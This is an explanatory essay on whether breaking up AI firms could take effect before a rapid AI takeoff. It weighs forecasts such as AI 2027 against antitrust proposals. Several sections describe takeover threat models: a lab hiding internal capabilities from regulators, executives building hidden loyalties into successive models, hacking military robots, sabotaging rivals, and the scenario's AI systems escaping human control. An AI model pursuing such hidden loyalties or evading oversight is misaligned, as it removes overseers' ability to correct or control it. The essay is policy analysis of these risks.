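# How AI takeoff speed determines whether market-structure remedies can matter

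## What takeoff speed and structural separation mean

Structural separation is a rule or court order that bars one firm from owning two layers of an industry. The best-known American case is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which split commercial banking from investment banking after the 1929 crash. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, proposes a similar split for artificial intelligence: a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. When an interviewer asked on 1 December 2026 whether Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, would have to divest one of the two, Jayapal said it would (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*).

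A split of this kind takes years to carry out. "AI takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some forecasters expect takeoff to last only months, because AI systems that do the work of AI researchers could keep improving the algorithms that run on existing chips. Others expect it to last years or decades. If takeoff begins soon and lasts only months, one company or government could gain a commanding lead before the terms of the split are settled.

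Jayapal first published the plan two months before that interview, on 1 October, in a release headed *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Modeled on the national bank charter, the plan would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, and a company that broke its terms could lose the right to operate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, a new federal authority would handle the rest, and charters would need reapproval every ten years. Separation is one of many conditions, along with government testing of high-risk systems before release and a shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could trigger. The plan would also close some indirect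 routes to joint control, including interlocking boards, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals.

As of late November this was a framework, not an introduced bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the text doesn't settle what counts as an AI company, or how its limits would apply to firms with different structures. The definition matters especially for Amazon, because chartered AI companies could not own retail businesses. Whether Amazon could keep both its cloud and retail businesses would depend on whether a cloud provider without its own models counts as an AI company. Jayapal's similar Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which aimed to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest, passed the House Judiciary Committee but never became law.

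### The AI stack and the ways to cut it

People in the industry speak of an "AI stack" with four layers. The bottom layer is chips. Cloud companies, the second layer, install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute. Developers use that compute to train and run models, which are the third layer. The top layer is applications such as chatbots and coding tools.

Several large firms work on more than one layer. Amazon rents out compute through Amazon Web Services, offers AI models through its Bedrock service, and develops its own Nova models. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine, so it spans the whole stack. Microsoft runs the Azure cloud and took a large stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, has invested in model developers that buy its chips. Anthropic is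 closer to a single-layer firm, since it mainly rents the compute it uses to train its Claude models.

There is more than one place to cut. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists four possible separations within AI. (The institute, a policy research group, would also bar large technology firms from owning energy companies and data centres.)

| Rule on AI Now's list | What it cuts apart | A firm it would affect |
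|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run | Cloud and models | Amazon, which has its own Nova models |
| Make Big Tech firms divest their cloud businesses | Cloud and everything else the firm does | Google, whose cloud would become a separate company |
| Keep foundation-model companies out of other AI-related markets | Models and, for example, applications | OpenAI, which sells both models and a chatbot |
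| Stop chip designers from investing in AI developers | Chips and models | Nvidia, which holds stakes in its customers |

Jayapal's split comes closest to the rule in the top row, though her ban on cross-equity stakes would also cover some of Nvidia's investments. All four separate layers without adding a competitor within any of them. If one developer has by far the best model, it still has the best model the day after its cloud-company owner sells it. The sale changes who controls the compute that the developer needs, and on what terms its rivals can get the same compute.

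Other tools leave ownership alone. A conduct rule governs how a firm behaves, for example by requiring a cloud company to offer rival developers the same chips at the same price as its own model team. Merger control stops firms from combining. AI Now wants regulators to look harder at partnerships as well as acquisitions. This makes sense because a cloud company can gain much of an owner's influence through an investment and a supply contract. But merger control does little about a firm such as Google, which built most of its layers itself.

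The term "ex ante rule", often listed with these tools, describes timing. An ex ante rule applies before anyone has proved a violation, whereas an antitrust judgment comes after. AI Now proposes ex ante rules for conduct, with bright-line rules against cloud giants favouring their own products. A separation can be ex ante too. Jayapal's charter would make the split a condition of entering the market, so no regulator would have to prove abuse first. Her framework also has a slower, after-the-fact version, in which companies that use their dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users could face separation orders. The timing matters here because a court case to break up a firm usually takes years before any assets change hands.

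Structural separation has support outside Jayapal's office. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), for example, puts it first in its blueprint for federal legislation.

### The harm that separation is meant to prevent

The ordinary case for splitting a firm concerns prices and choice. A company that owns both a cloud and a model can charge rival developers more for compute, or serve them last when chips are scarce, leaving customers with fewer products at higher prices. Jayapal goes further, objecting in her release to a market structure that gives "a very few companies all the power over our data". She argues that separation would stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. In an op-ed for The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she adds that the charter would let alternative, responsible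 models emerge.

Writers on takeoff worry about something more extreme, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. How large a lead is needed depends on the circumstances. According to the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

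People disagree about whether anyone has ever held such an advantage. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed heavily to those conquests. Another candidate was the United States in 1945, with a handful of atomic bombs and no nuclear rival. One participant doubted even that, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world, it would have been hard for any small group inside it to do so. Her point bears directly on AI companies, which are also small groups within a country.

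In the same discussion Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put rough numbers on what a company would need. If AI made a team with a $1 billion budget a thousand times as productive, the team would command the equivalent of $1 trillion a year, still less than the world spends on its armed forces. A ten-thousandfold gain would bring it to $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output. Christiano also thought that a firm that dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's. He allowed one exception, for an abrupt shift in the value of different resources. If AI research capacity suddenly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. If the same shift came slowly, others would have time to buy in, copy or regulate. On this view, whether a commercial lead becomes decisive depends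 mostly on how fast the shift happens, and especially on whether it takes others by surprise.

A lead can also do serious damage well short of world domination, for instance by giving one company lasting leverage over a government that depends on it. So separation might affect these lesser harms even if it fails to prevent world domination.

### How to measure a takeoff

People often mean different things by fast and slow takeoff. Bostrom measured takeoff by the time a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence vastly exceeding that of all humanity combined. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he classed a takeoff lasting minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. He expected a slow takeoff to give governments and other institutions time to react. Many people now use "fast" for a takeoff of several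 months, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

Christiano prefers to measure takeoff by the growth of the world economy. In his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. If growth jumped straight from 3% to 100%, output would have risen by only about 13% in the four years before the jump, so the takeoff would count as fast. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the term, also includes a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which growth never reaches such rates.

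Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would leave regulators dealing with an economy growing at several times its normal rate. Smooth technical progress can also count as a fast takeoff by his definition. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains why by dividing the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, and the economy has grown by only about a quarter over the four years before it. Christiano's definition therefore classes this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate throughout.

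Another approach is to measure what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His central estimate in 2023 was about three years, with systems far better than humans arriving within a year after that, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

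Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* for watching the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, instead of economic growth. He thinks this point could come years before growth picks up. Transforming an economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, while gaining political or military control might need much less. A single system that cost $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be well worth it as a political strategist. Kokotajlo also points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

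Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance, though not a certainty, that the point of no return will come first. He says Christiano was not persuaded, partly because Christiano expects companies to be able to deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies. If Kokotajlo is right, a legislature that waits for AI to show up in the growth figures before ordering a breakup could act too late.

Kokotajlo's definition of slow takeoff is awkward for the question of breakups. He would call a takeoff slower the more the period before the point of no return meets five conditions, including early warning shots, wide awareness of the risk, and AI progress spread across many projects instead of concentrated in a few. Separation is supposed to help with roughly that last condition, so anyone who used this definition to conclude that breakups work best in slow takeoffs would be arguing partly in a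 circle. Defining takeoff speed by duration avoids this problem. It also suits the subject because courts and legislatures work to a calendar, at least until AI speeds up their work.

### When a takeoff starts and how fast it runs

How fast a takeoff goes is a separate question from when it begins. Someone can expect human-level AI in two years followed by a takeoff that lasts a decade, or human-level AI in 2050 followed by a takeoff that lasts three weeks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Neither date implies how long the takeoff beyond human level would last.

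For a breakup both quantities count. Let W be the warning time, the time left before the takeoff begins. Let D be the time from its beginning until somebody's lead becomes too large to undo, which may be well before the takeoff ends. Let L be the remedy lag, the time from starting a case or bill to a market that has actually changed. The remedy can affect who holds power only if

L < W + D.

If L is six years, a takeoff that begins in ten years and is decided within three months leaves enough time, because the separated firms will have been in place for four years when it starts. One that begins next year and takes four years to decide does not. So a breakup can come in time for a fast takeoff but too late for a slower one. When D is only a few months, whether the breakup comes in time depends almost entirely on W, which shrinks every year that a proposal remains a framework.

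W and D may also be linked. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that a late start and a slow climb would be the best combination if it were available. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work.) But it argues that a slow climb is more likely if the start comes soon, partly because there are only a handful of leading laboratories now and coordination among them may be easier than it will be later. Also, for any given date at which AI becomes far superhuman, a slower takeoff must have begun earlier, so a longer D means a shorter W. The total time is the same, but the effects of AI are plain to see for more of it. That could help a bill pass Congress, though the firms it aimed to split would by then be richer and better able to resist.

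## The view that a software surge would outrun any breakup

Some people who expect a fast takeoff think the fight to get a separation bill through Congress hardly matters, because the contest for power would be over before any court or agency finished its work. They have in mind a software surge (also called a software intelligence explosion), a rapid rise in AI capability from better algorithms and training on existing chips. In their account, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers inside one laboratory, which speeds up progress there. The laboratory's lead grows very large before rivals or courts can respond, and whoever controls the laboratory uses that lead to take power.

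This case against breakups draws on writers whose main subject is not competition law. The most detailed account of a software surge is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. It is meant to describe one plausible future, and the group acknowledges that the decisive year could go about five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

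### How one laboratory pulls ahead

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that helps with AI research, and it uses its best models internally before selling them. The scenario tracks the effect with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 3 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it.

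| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Meanwhile, outside the research team |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Several competitors match the model OpenBrain was selling in late 2025 |
| January 2027 | 3 | Only about 250 cleared staff and officials, plus some spies, know what the new model can do |
| March 2027 | 4 | Chinese engineers are trying to run a copy of the January model, which China has stolen |
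| June 2027 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's own staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House makes plans to protect the American lead |
| September 2027 | 50 | China's leading laboratory is two months behind |

The secrecy matters for any remedy because regulators can't respond to abilities they don't know about. Davidson and two co-authors point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. As of April 2025, no rule required a company to disclose what its internal models could do.

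A company that finds a better training method can apply it to the chips it already has, without the usual delay of adding hardware. Getting ten times as much compute would require it to buy chips, find power and build data centres, which takes years and is hard to hide.

But this becomes a surge only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this requires each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance, over many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. They compare this to the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers, but by so little that the effect died out almost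 at once. They put the chance of accelerating progress in AI at roughly even.

### Why rivals and courts would react too late

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology can accelerate much more than human thought, negotiation and official timetables, whereas a general speed-up would be harmless if everything sped up together. They imagine the technical progress of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, with political events compressed to match. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours. The same compression can be pictured as people living through the century at its normal length but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

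They give a small real-world example from 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least fifteen days' public notice. If AI research were running ten times faster than before, fifteen days would cover five months of progress at the old pace. An antitrust case has many such waiting periods, and judges can shorten only some of them.

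The AI Futures Project's scenario also includes political obstacles. OpenBrain cultivates the White House because only the executive branch could still stop it. Congress and the courts are "too slow", divided, poorly informed and inclined to defer to the president. In July 2027 the trailing American companies see that they can no longer compete and ask for rules to hold OpenBrain back, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support.

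A month later officials draw up a contingency plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if the lead over China comes under threat. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. This may be the best political argument for the view, because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to merge its AI companies rather than break them up. Forethought also expects some pressure to merge them, and cites a congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AI.

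A breakup comes in time only if its remedy lag is shorter than W + D, the warning time plus the time until the lead cannot be undone. For a breakup suit filed when *AI 2027* came out in 2025, W + D was about two and a half years. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, puts its point of no return in late 2027. The AI systems don't openly take over until 2030, and until then life goes on fairly normally and people still formally approve decisions. A divestiture order in 2029 would therefore be more than a year late, even though it would seem to have come in time.

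*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considers a pace of 60%, which would delay the automated coder to early 2028. Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) is two years.

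Combining these dates with that duration puts superintelligence between mid-2029 and early 2030, about two and a half to three years after December 2026. If a breakup takes six years from then, it would finish roughly three years too late. These forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed development would lengthen W or D.

### How a three-month lead becomes a thirty-month gap

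On this view, a three-month lead could be harder for a good competitor to close during a surge than it sounds, because "three months ahead" can mean two things. The calendar lead is how many months a rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how far apart the two are at one moment, measured in months of progress at the old pace. The two numbers are normally the same, but during a surge the capability gap is larger than the calendar lead.

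Call the calendar lead c, since L already stands for the remedy lag. Before the surge, both companies make one month of progress per month. At time zero the leader reaches a threshold, such as AI that can do its researchers' jobs, and from then on it moves g times as fast. Measure both companies' positions from that threshold. After t months the leader has advanced by gt. The rival, which started c months below the threshold and is still moving at the old pace, is at t − c. So

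gap = gt − (t − c) = c + (g − 1)t.

The rival reaches the threshold when t = c. At that moment the gap is

c + (g − 1)c = gc.

After that the rival also moves g times as fast, so the gap stays at gc. The calendar lead is still c, because the rival reaches every level c months after the leader.

With a tenfold speed-up and a three-month lead, the gap starts at 3 months and grows by 9 each month, reaching 30 after three months. With a twofold speed-up and a four-month lead, it grows by only one month each month, from 4 to 8 after four months. A 30-month gap is the difference between a strong product and one from two and a half years earlier. An 8-month gap is a familiar kind of commercial advantage, and it would be hard to dominate a country with it.

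According to Forethought, Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. At that ninefold speed-up, a four-month lead would become a 36-month gap. Forethought compares three years of progress to the difference between GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, and ChatGPT. A four-month lead is realistic. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an analysis that puts Chinese models about four months behind on one index of capabilities, though the forecasters suspect the true lag is larger.

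The result rests on several simplifications, and they don't all push the same way.

If the leader is c months ahead, the gap equals the progress it made in the last c months. For example, if the leader ran at 10 times the old pace last month and 25 times this month, a two-month lead is worth 35 months of progress at the old pace. Something similar can happen to wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two economies following the same curve, E(t) = e^(t²), with one a single time unit ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large when the follower is at t = 1 and about 150 times as large when the follower is at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

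Diminishing returns, however, can shrink the lead. The AI Futures Project notes that if human researchers would have hit the limits of an approach in five years, AI researchers working a hundred times faster would hit them in about 18 days. Suppose the leader in the first example has 60 months of old-pace progress left before it reaches a limit. It reaches the limit six months after the threshold, so the 30-month gap holds from month three to month six, and the rival catches up completely by month nine. In that case, the leader has a few months to turn the gap into a more lasting advantage.

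The scenario's multipliers also apply only to algorithms. Its writers attribute about half of normal progress to growth in compute, which doesn't speed up, so when algorithmic progress is ten times faster, overall progress is only about five times faster. That cuts the 30-month gap to about 15 months.

**No copying.** If the rival shortens its delay by copying the leader, the gap shrinks by g months for every month saved. In the first example, if the rival learns enough from the leader to arrive after two months instead of three, the gap is 20 months.

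Real automation would probably come in stages rather than at a single threshold. If AI first doubled the leader's pace and only later raised it tenfold, a three-month lead would produce a gap of 6 months for a while before the gap grew to 30. The final gap is the same, but outsiders get a warning, and D is longer.

Another, less obvious assumption is that the rival speeds up as much as the leader did once it reaches the threshold. If it has fewer chips and manages only a fivefold gain against the leader's tenfold one, the gap keeps growing by five months of ordinary progress every month, and the calendar lead grows too. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese laboratory has the stolen model but works at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mainly for lack of compute. Structural separation bears most on this assumption, because the assumption depends on who can get chips.

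### From a gap to power

A company with a far better model would still have to use it to gain power. Forethought argues that the danger comes from a few people having abilities that nobody else has, in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. If many groups had these abilities, they could hold one another in check. A chief executive with sole access could direct AI systems to design autonomous weapons without hiring engineers who might reveal the plan, or to hack military robots already in service. A small force may be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

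The slower route is through the company's customers. An executive could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after, until their successors were running military systems. The size of the gap matters directly here because if one company is years ahead, no outside auditor understands its systems well enough to find the loyalty, and the armed forces may have nobody else to buy from.

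The leader can also use its position to keep the gap open. Lifland suggested on AXRP that the leader might buy chips from weaker competitors, because it would earn more from each chip than they would. Forethought adds that the leader could lobby for restrictions on rivals or sabotage their training runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe methods that might be legal, such as buying up power sites and mineral rights before others see their value, or filing patents on an enormous scale.

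All this makes the number of leading laboratories important, but not decisive. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if there is only one, and still serious if there are several. Lifland thinks having three companies would be much better than having one for limiting the concentration of power. But separation does not add laboratories, and most of what Forethought recommends does not change ownership: rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, sharing of capabilities with several independent bodies, and military purchases from more than one supplier. Some of these could go into a procurement contract, which a government can sign much faster than it can break up a company.

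### Where its supporters have doubts

The writers don't rank the steps of the argument by strength, but most of the doubts they volunteer concern the speed of the surge. In the original forecast behind *AI 2027*, the length of each takeoff stage depended on a guess about how long human researchers would need to complete it without AI help. For the stage from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, the guess was 3.5 years. The forecasters divided this by an AI speedup multiplier that rose from 5 to 25 during the stage, which gave about four months. If the true figure were seven years, the result would be eight months. Lifland told AXRP that these human-only estimates were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask the question. Some of the numbers came from Kokotajlo's ideas, which Lifland roughly extrapolated to later stages.

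The group has also found errors, and the ones it describes had made AI progress look too fast. Its first model for predicting the arrival of superhuman coders left out diminishing returns by treating a doubling of research speed as a doubling of progress. More recently, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the time needed to retrain a model before a new algorithm helps, which reduced the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. One of its three forecasters now also gives a 25% chance that bottlenecks missing from the forecasting model would stretch a takeoff to at least six months.

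Lifland's median forecast for the time from automated coder to superintelligence is two years, but the 80th percentile is ten years or a bit more. That implies about a one-in-five chance that this stretch lasts a decade, long enough to finish a six-year breakup begun after the automated coder arrived. On these numbers, a surge would outrun most breakups but not all of them. Lifland also said that slower takeoffs feel less pressing because people can still do something about them later. That is a sensible reason to write about fast takeoffs, but it doesn't make slow ones unlikely.

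The supporters are even less sure how a lead would become power. Asked what would happen if several companies had AI that did what they wanted, Lifland was unsure whether one of them could cement its position, and thought it would depend largely on who gained control of the government. *AI 2027* gives limited help on this question because, in the ending where the race continues, the AI systems pursue their own goals and OpenBrain's executives lose control along with everyone else. The case that a company's owners would end up in control rests mainly on work at Forethought, which presents its routes to a coup as possibilities to prevent and gives no overall probability.

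## The view that separation must be in place before a surge

If a software surge would leave no time for a breakup, one answer is to finish the breakup before the surge starts. The remedy lag L must then fit within the warning time W, without counting on any of D. Most people who hold this view work on competition policy, and they would want separation even if no surge ever came. They think that who owns what early on decides which companies can later get chips, customers and money, and so which of them can lead. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that laws and policies had helped to concentrate control of AI in a small group of Silicon Valley firms, which, if true, suggests that law could also change the market.

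### Why its supporters would not wait

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that the AI industry changes much more slowly than its products, in reply to the common complaint that AI moves too fast for any rule to keep up. Chips and cloud computing cost so much to provide that a few firms supply everyone else, and a new model every few months does not change that. A rule about who may own a cloud company should therefore stay useful for longer than a rule about what a chatbot may do.

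Events since 2024 support this view for compute, but less so for models. In December 2025 Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to *Brookings Panelists* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). Leadership among model developers has changed much faster, even though no one has separated the labs from cloud providers. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that by November 2024 sixteen labs had beaten the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Anthropic's share of the market for selling model access to businesses rose from about 12% in 2023 to 32% by April 2026, ahead of OpenAI and Google.

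Waiting also makes regulation politically harder. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is young, regulators know too little to act well, and by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to stop them. Narechania and Sitaraman think regulators already know enough about the structure of AI to act, but they would hold back where they are unsure. For example, they don't know whether combining chips with cloud computing helps customers, so they suggest that regulators could leave those two layers together for now and rely on equal-treatment rules or a public cloud.

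Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, also wants rules, but cautions that lawmakers who write them in the middle of a transition tend to define the future in terms of what they already know. A separation law could therefore draw the line in the wrong place. Splitting cloud providers from model developers, for example, would do little if the decisive asset turned out to be a model that its developer never sold.

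### Why lawsuits would not do the same job

A lab that suspects its cloud supplier of favouring the supplier's own models would have a weak case under current American antitrust law. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from internet providers that bought wholesale access to AT&T's lines. AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own internet service cheaply, leaving them no room for profit. The Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell them wholesale access, and so no duty to treat them as well as it treated itself. In 2004 it had also declined to adopt the doctrine that a monopolist must share a facility its competitors cannot do without.

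Narechania and Sitaraman add that an agency has to sue firms one at a time, and that the market can keep consolidating while it does so. Private companies can sue too, they note, but the ones with the best evidence are often customers of the firm they would be suing. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, similarly criticize slow, after-the-fact enforcement in technology markets generally.

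A separation written into law in advance avoids most of this. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying commodities from companies in which they held a stake, with an exception for one commodity. A regulator enforcing such a rule mainly has to find out who owns what. A rule requiring equal treatment is much harder to enforce, because the regulator must compare prices and service across many customers, some of whom will be afraid to complain. Separation can still be slow, since Congress may need years to pass the statute.

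### How an integrated firm pulls ahead in a slow takeoff

When takeoff is slow, an integrated firm has years to turn a modest advantage into a large one. This starts with costs, because training a leading model requires a large fixed outlay while serving one more customer costs little. The developer with the most customers therefore pays the least per customer for training. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on compute for leading systems had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, the cost would have reached about $3.8 billion by 2026. Unless revenue grows as fast, the market can support fewer and fewer developers.

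Suppose one of these developers belongs to a cloud company with a 30% margin, a figure Narechania and Sitaraman use as an example. A rival lab that spends $1 billion gets compute that cost $700 million to provide, so the cloud company keeps $300 million. If the company spends that profit and $1 billion of its own on compute for its in-house lab, at cost, the lab gets almost twice as much compute as the rival. The lab's better model then attracts more customers, whose payments buy more compute for the next round. This example somewhat overstates the integrated firm's advantage, because the firm cannot rent out at a profit the chips its own lab uses. However, a firm that expects to lead in AI may be willing to give up that profit.

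Economists call it foreclosure when a firm shuts rivals out by controlling something they need. In a shortage, a cloud company can do this by serving its own lab first and keeping a rival waiting for months, whatever the rival offers to pay. Exclusive contracts can also create this risk. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing its own models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. That has not happened. OpenAI's own Stargate project is heading towards ten gigawatts of data centres, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. The Microsoft case suggests that a large enough customer can sometimes escape foreclosure.

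Integration also has benefits. It can lower prices, because a single owner adds one markup where two separate firms would each add their own. It avoids disputes between a supplier and a customer that have each built equipment around the other. Korinek and Vipra weigh these benefits against the risks and do not call for a general breakup.

They worry more about power. If AI could do any work that people do, the market for leading models would be the whole economy, and they expect whoever controlled it to gain unprecedented social and political influence. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a more familiar route to power, in which rich companies lobby to delay rules on their own industry and to shape broader tax and labour policy. On their account, each year of a slow takeoff makes a separation law more useful but harder to pass.

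### When shutting out rivals pays

The working paper *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, April 2026) models the incentive mathematically. It considers a provider that sells inference (running a trained model to answer requests) to app developers and also has its own app. An app's quality depends partly on the speed and reliability of the inference (a share α) and partly on the developer's own effort. The provider chooses how good a service to give its rivals.

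The model makes some strong assumptions. There is only one provider, all rival apps are alike, and consumers choose among apps by a standard formula (logit demand) in which each app's market share rises with its quality and falls with its price. A single number stands for how readily rivals leave when service gets worse. Under these assumptions the provider gives its own app better service if

α · m · S · (1 − S + s) > p · ρ · η / q.

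The left side is what the provider gains by taking customers from rivals, where m is its profit margin on its own app, S is that app's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue it loses when rivals leave, which depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival uses the service, the sensitivity η of that probability to service quality, and the quality q that rivals receive.

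As a simplified example, suppose a provider earns $4 a month in fees for each user of a rival app and $10 a month for each user of its own. If it gives the rival bad service and 100 users leave, it loses $400 a month in fees. If half of them move to the provider's app, it earns $500 a month from them, more than it lost. If only a quarter do, it earns $250 and would have done better to treat the rival fairly.

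The paper also has a two-period version of its model, which Besanson calls "open early, closed late". The provider treats everyone equally at first, so that developers build their products around its service. Once switching has become expensive, it lets the service to rivals get worse until they are only just willing to stay. Fair treatment today is therefore weak evidence of fair treatment later, which is probably the model's best argument for acting early.

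Besanson applies the model to four companies and finds that Google has the strongest incentive, with an estimated quality gap of 0.27 on a 0-to-1 scale. The published inputs do not support that figure. The gap in the model equals the left side of the condition minus the right side, divided by a cost parameter that the paper sets to 1. With the paper's values for Google (α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and twenty rivals), the left side cannot exceed about 0.08 whatever the market shares are. Besanson presents the results as a rough comparison of risk because no systematic public measurements of actual gaps existed. The ranking depends mainly on each company's profit margin and how far it has expanded into its own products, both inferred from public data. Besanson finds that the ranking holds under reasonable changes to two inputs set by judgement. The trade-off does not depend on these numbers.

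The model also does not cover chips rented to rival labs for training or research, which is the case that matters most for a surge. The same reasoning probably applies there, except that in a chip shortage, a cloud company that turns a rival lab away can rent the capacity to someone else at once and lose almost no revenue. Shutting out a rival therefore costs the company least when compute is most valuable. A real lab can try another cloud, but that helps little if every cloud is full.

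Separation also would not stop a developer from keeping its best model to itself for as long as it likes, another mechanism in the paper. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong at cybersecurity, to about twelve partners. Besanson treats this as a probable case of legitimate caution, since Anthropic explained its reasons, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and committed to a broader release once safeguards were ready. But a developer could restrict a model without such reasons, and selling off a cloud business would not prevent it. Besanson prefers conduct rules, such as equal service quality and published reasons for restricting a model, and regards structural separation as a last resort because it eliminates the savings from running both businesses together.

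### What a bust would do to ownership

The mechanisms described so far assume that the AI boom continues. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warned in November that a railroad-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the 1890s many American railroads went bankrupt, and financiers merged them into a few large systems. Similarly, an AI lab that rents its compute with investors' money would have to sell itself or its assets if that money stopped. The buyers with cash would include companies that make their money from advertising, retail or office software.

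Past busts sometimes left behind infrastructure that newcomers could use. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, argues that the conditions that spread those benefits widely are missing this time. Models with downloadable weights may be an exception, because people could keep using them after their developer failed. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer argues that policymakers should prepare now to refuse to rescue large technology companies.

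If a bust came before a surge, it would determine which labs were left to take part in the surge. If a law already separated clouds from model developers, a cloud company could not buy a failing lab, but merger control would have to cover purchases by other labs. Separation could also leave fewer labs if it took effect just before a bust, because a lab with a rich parent can survive a few bad years that an independent one may not.

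### What changes when chips are fixed

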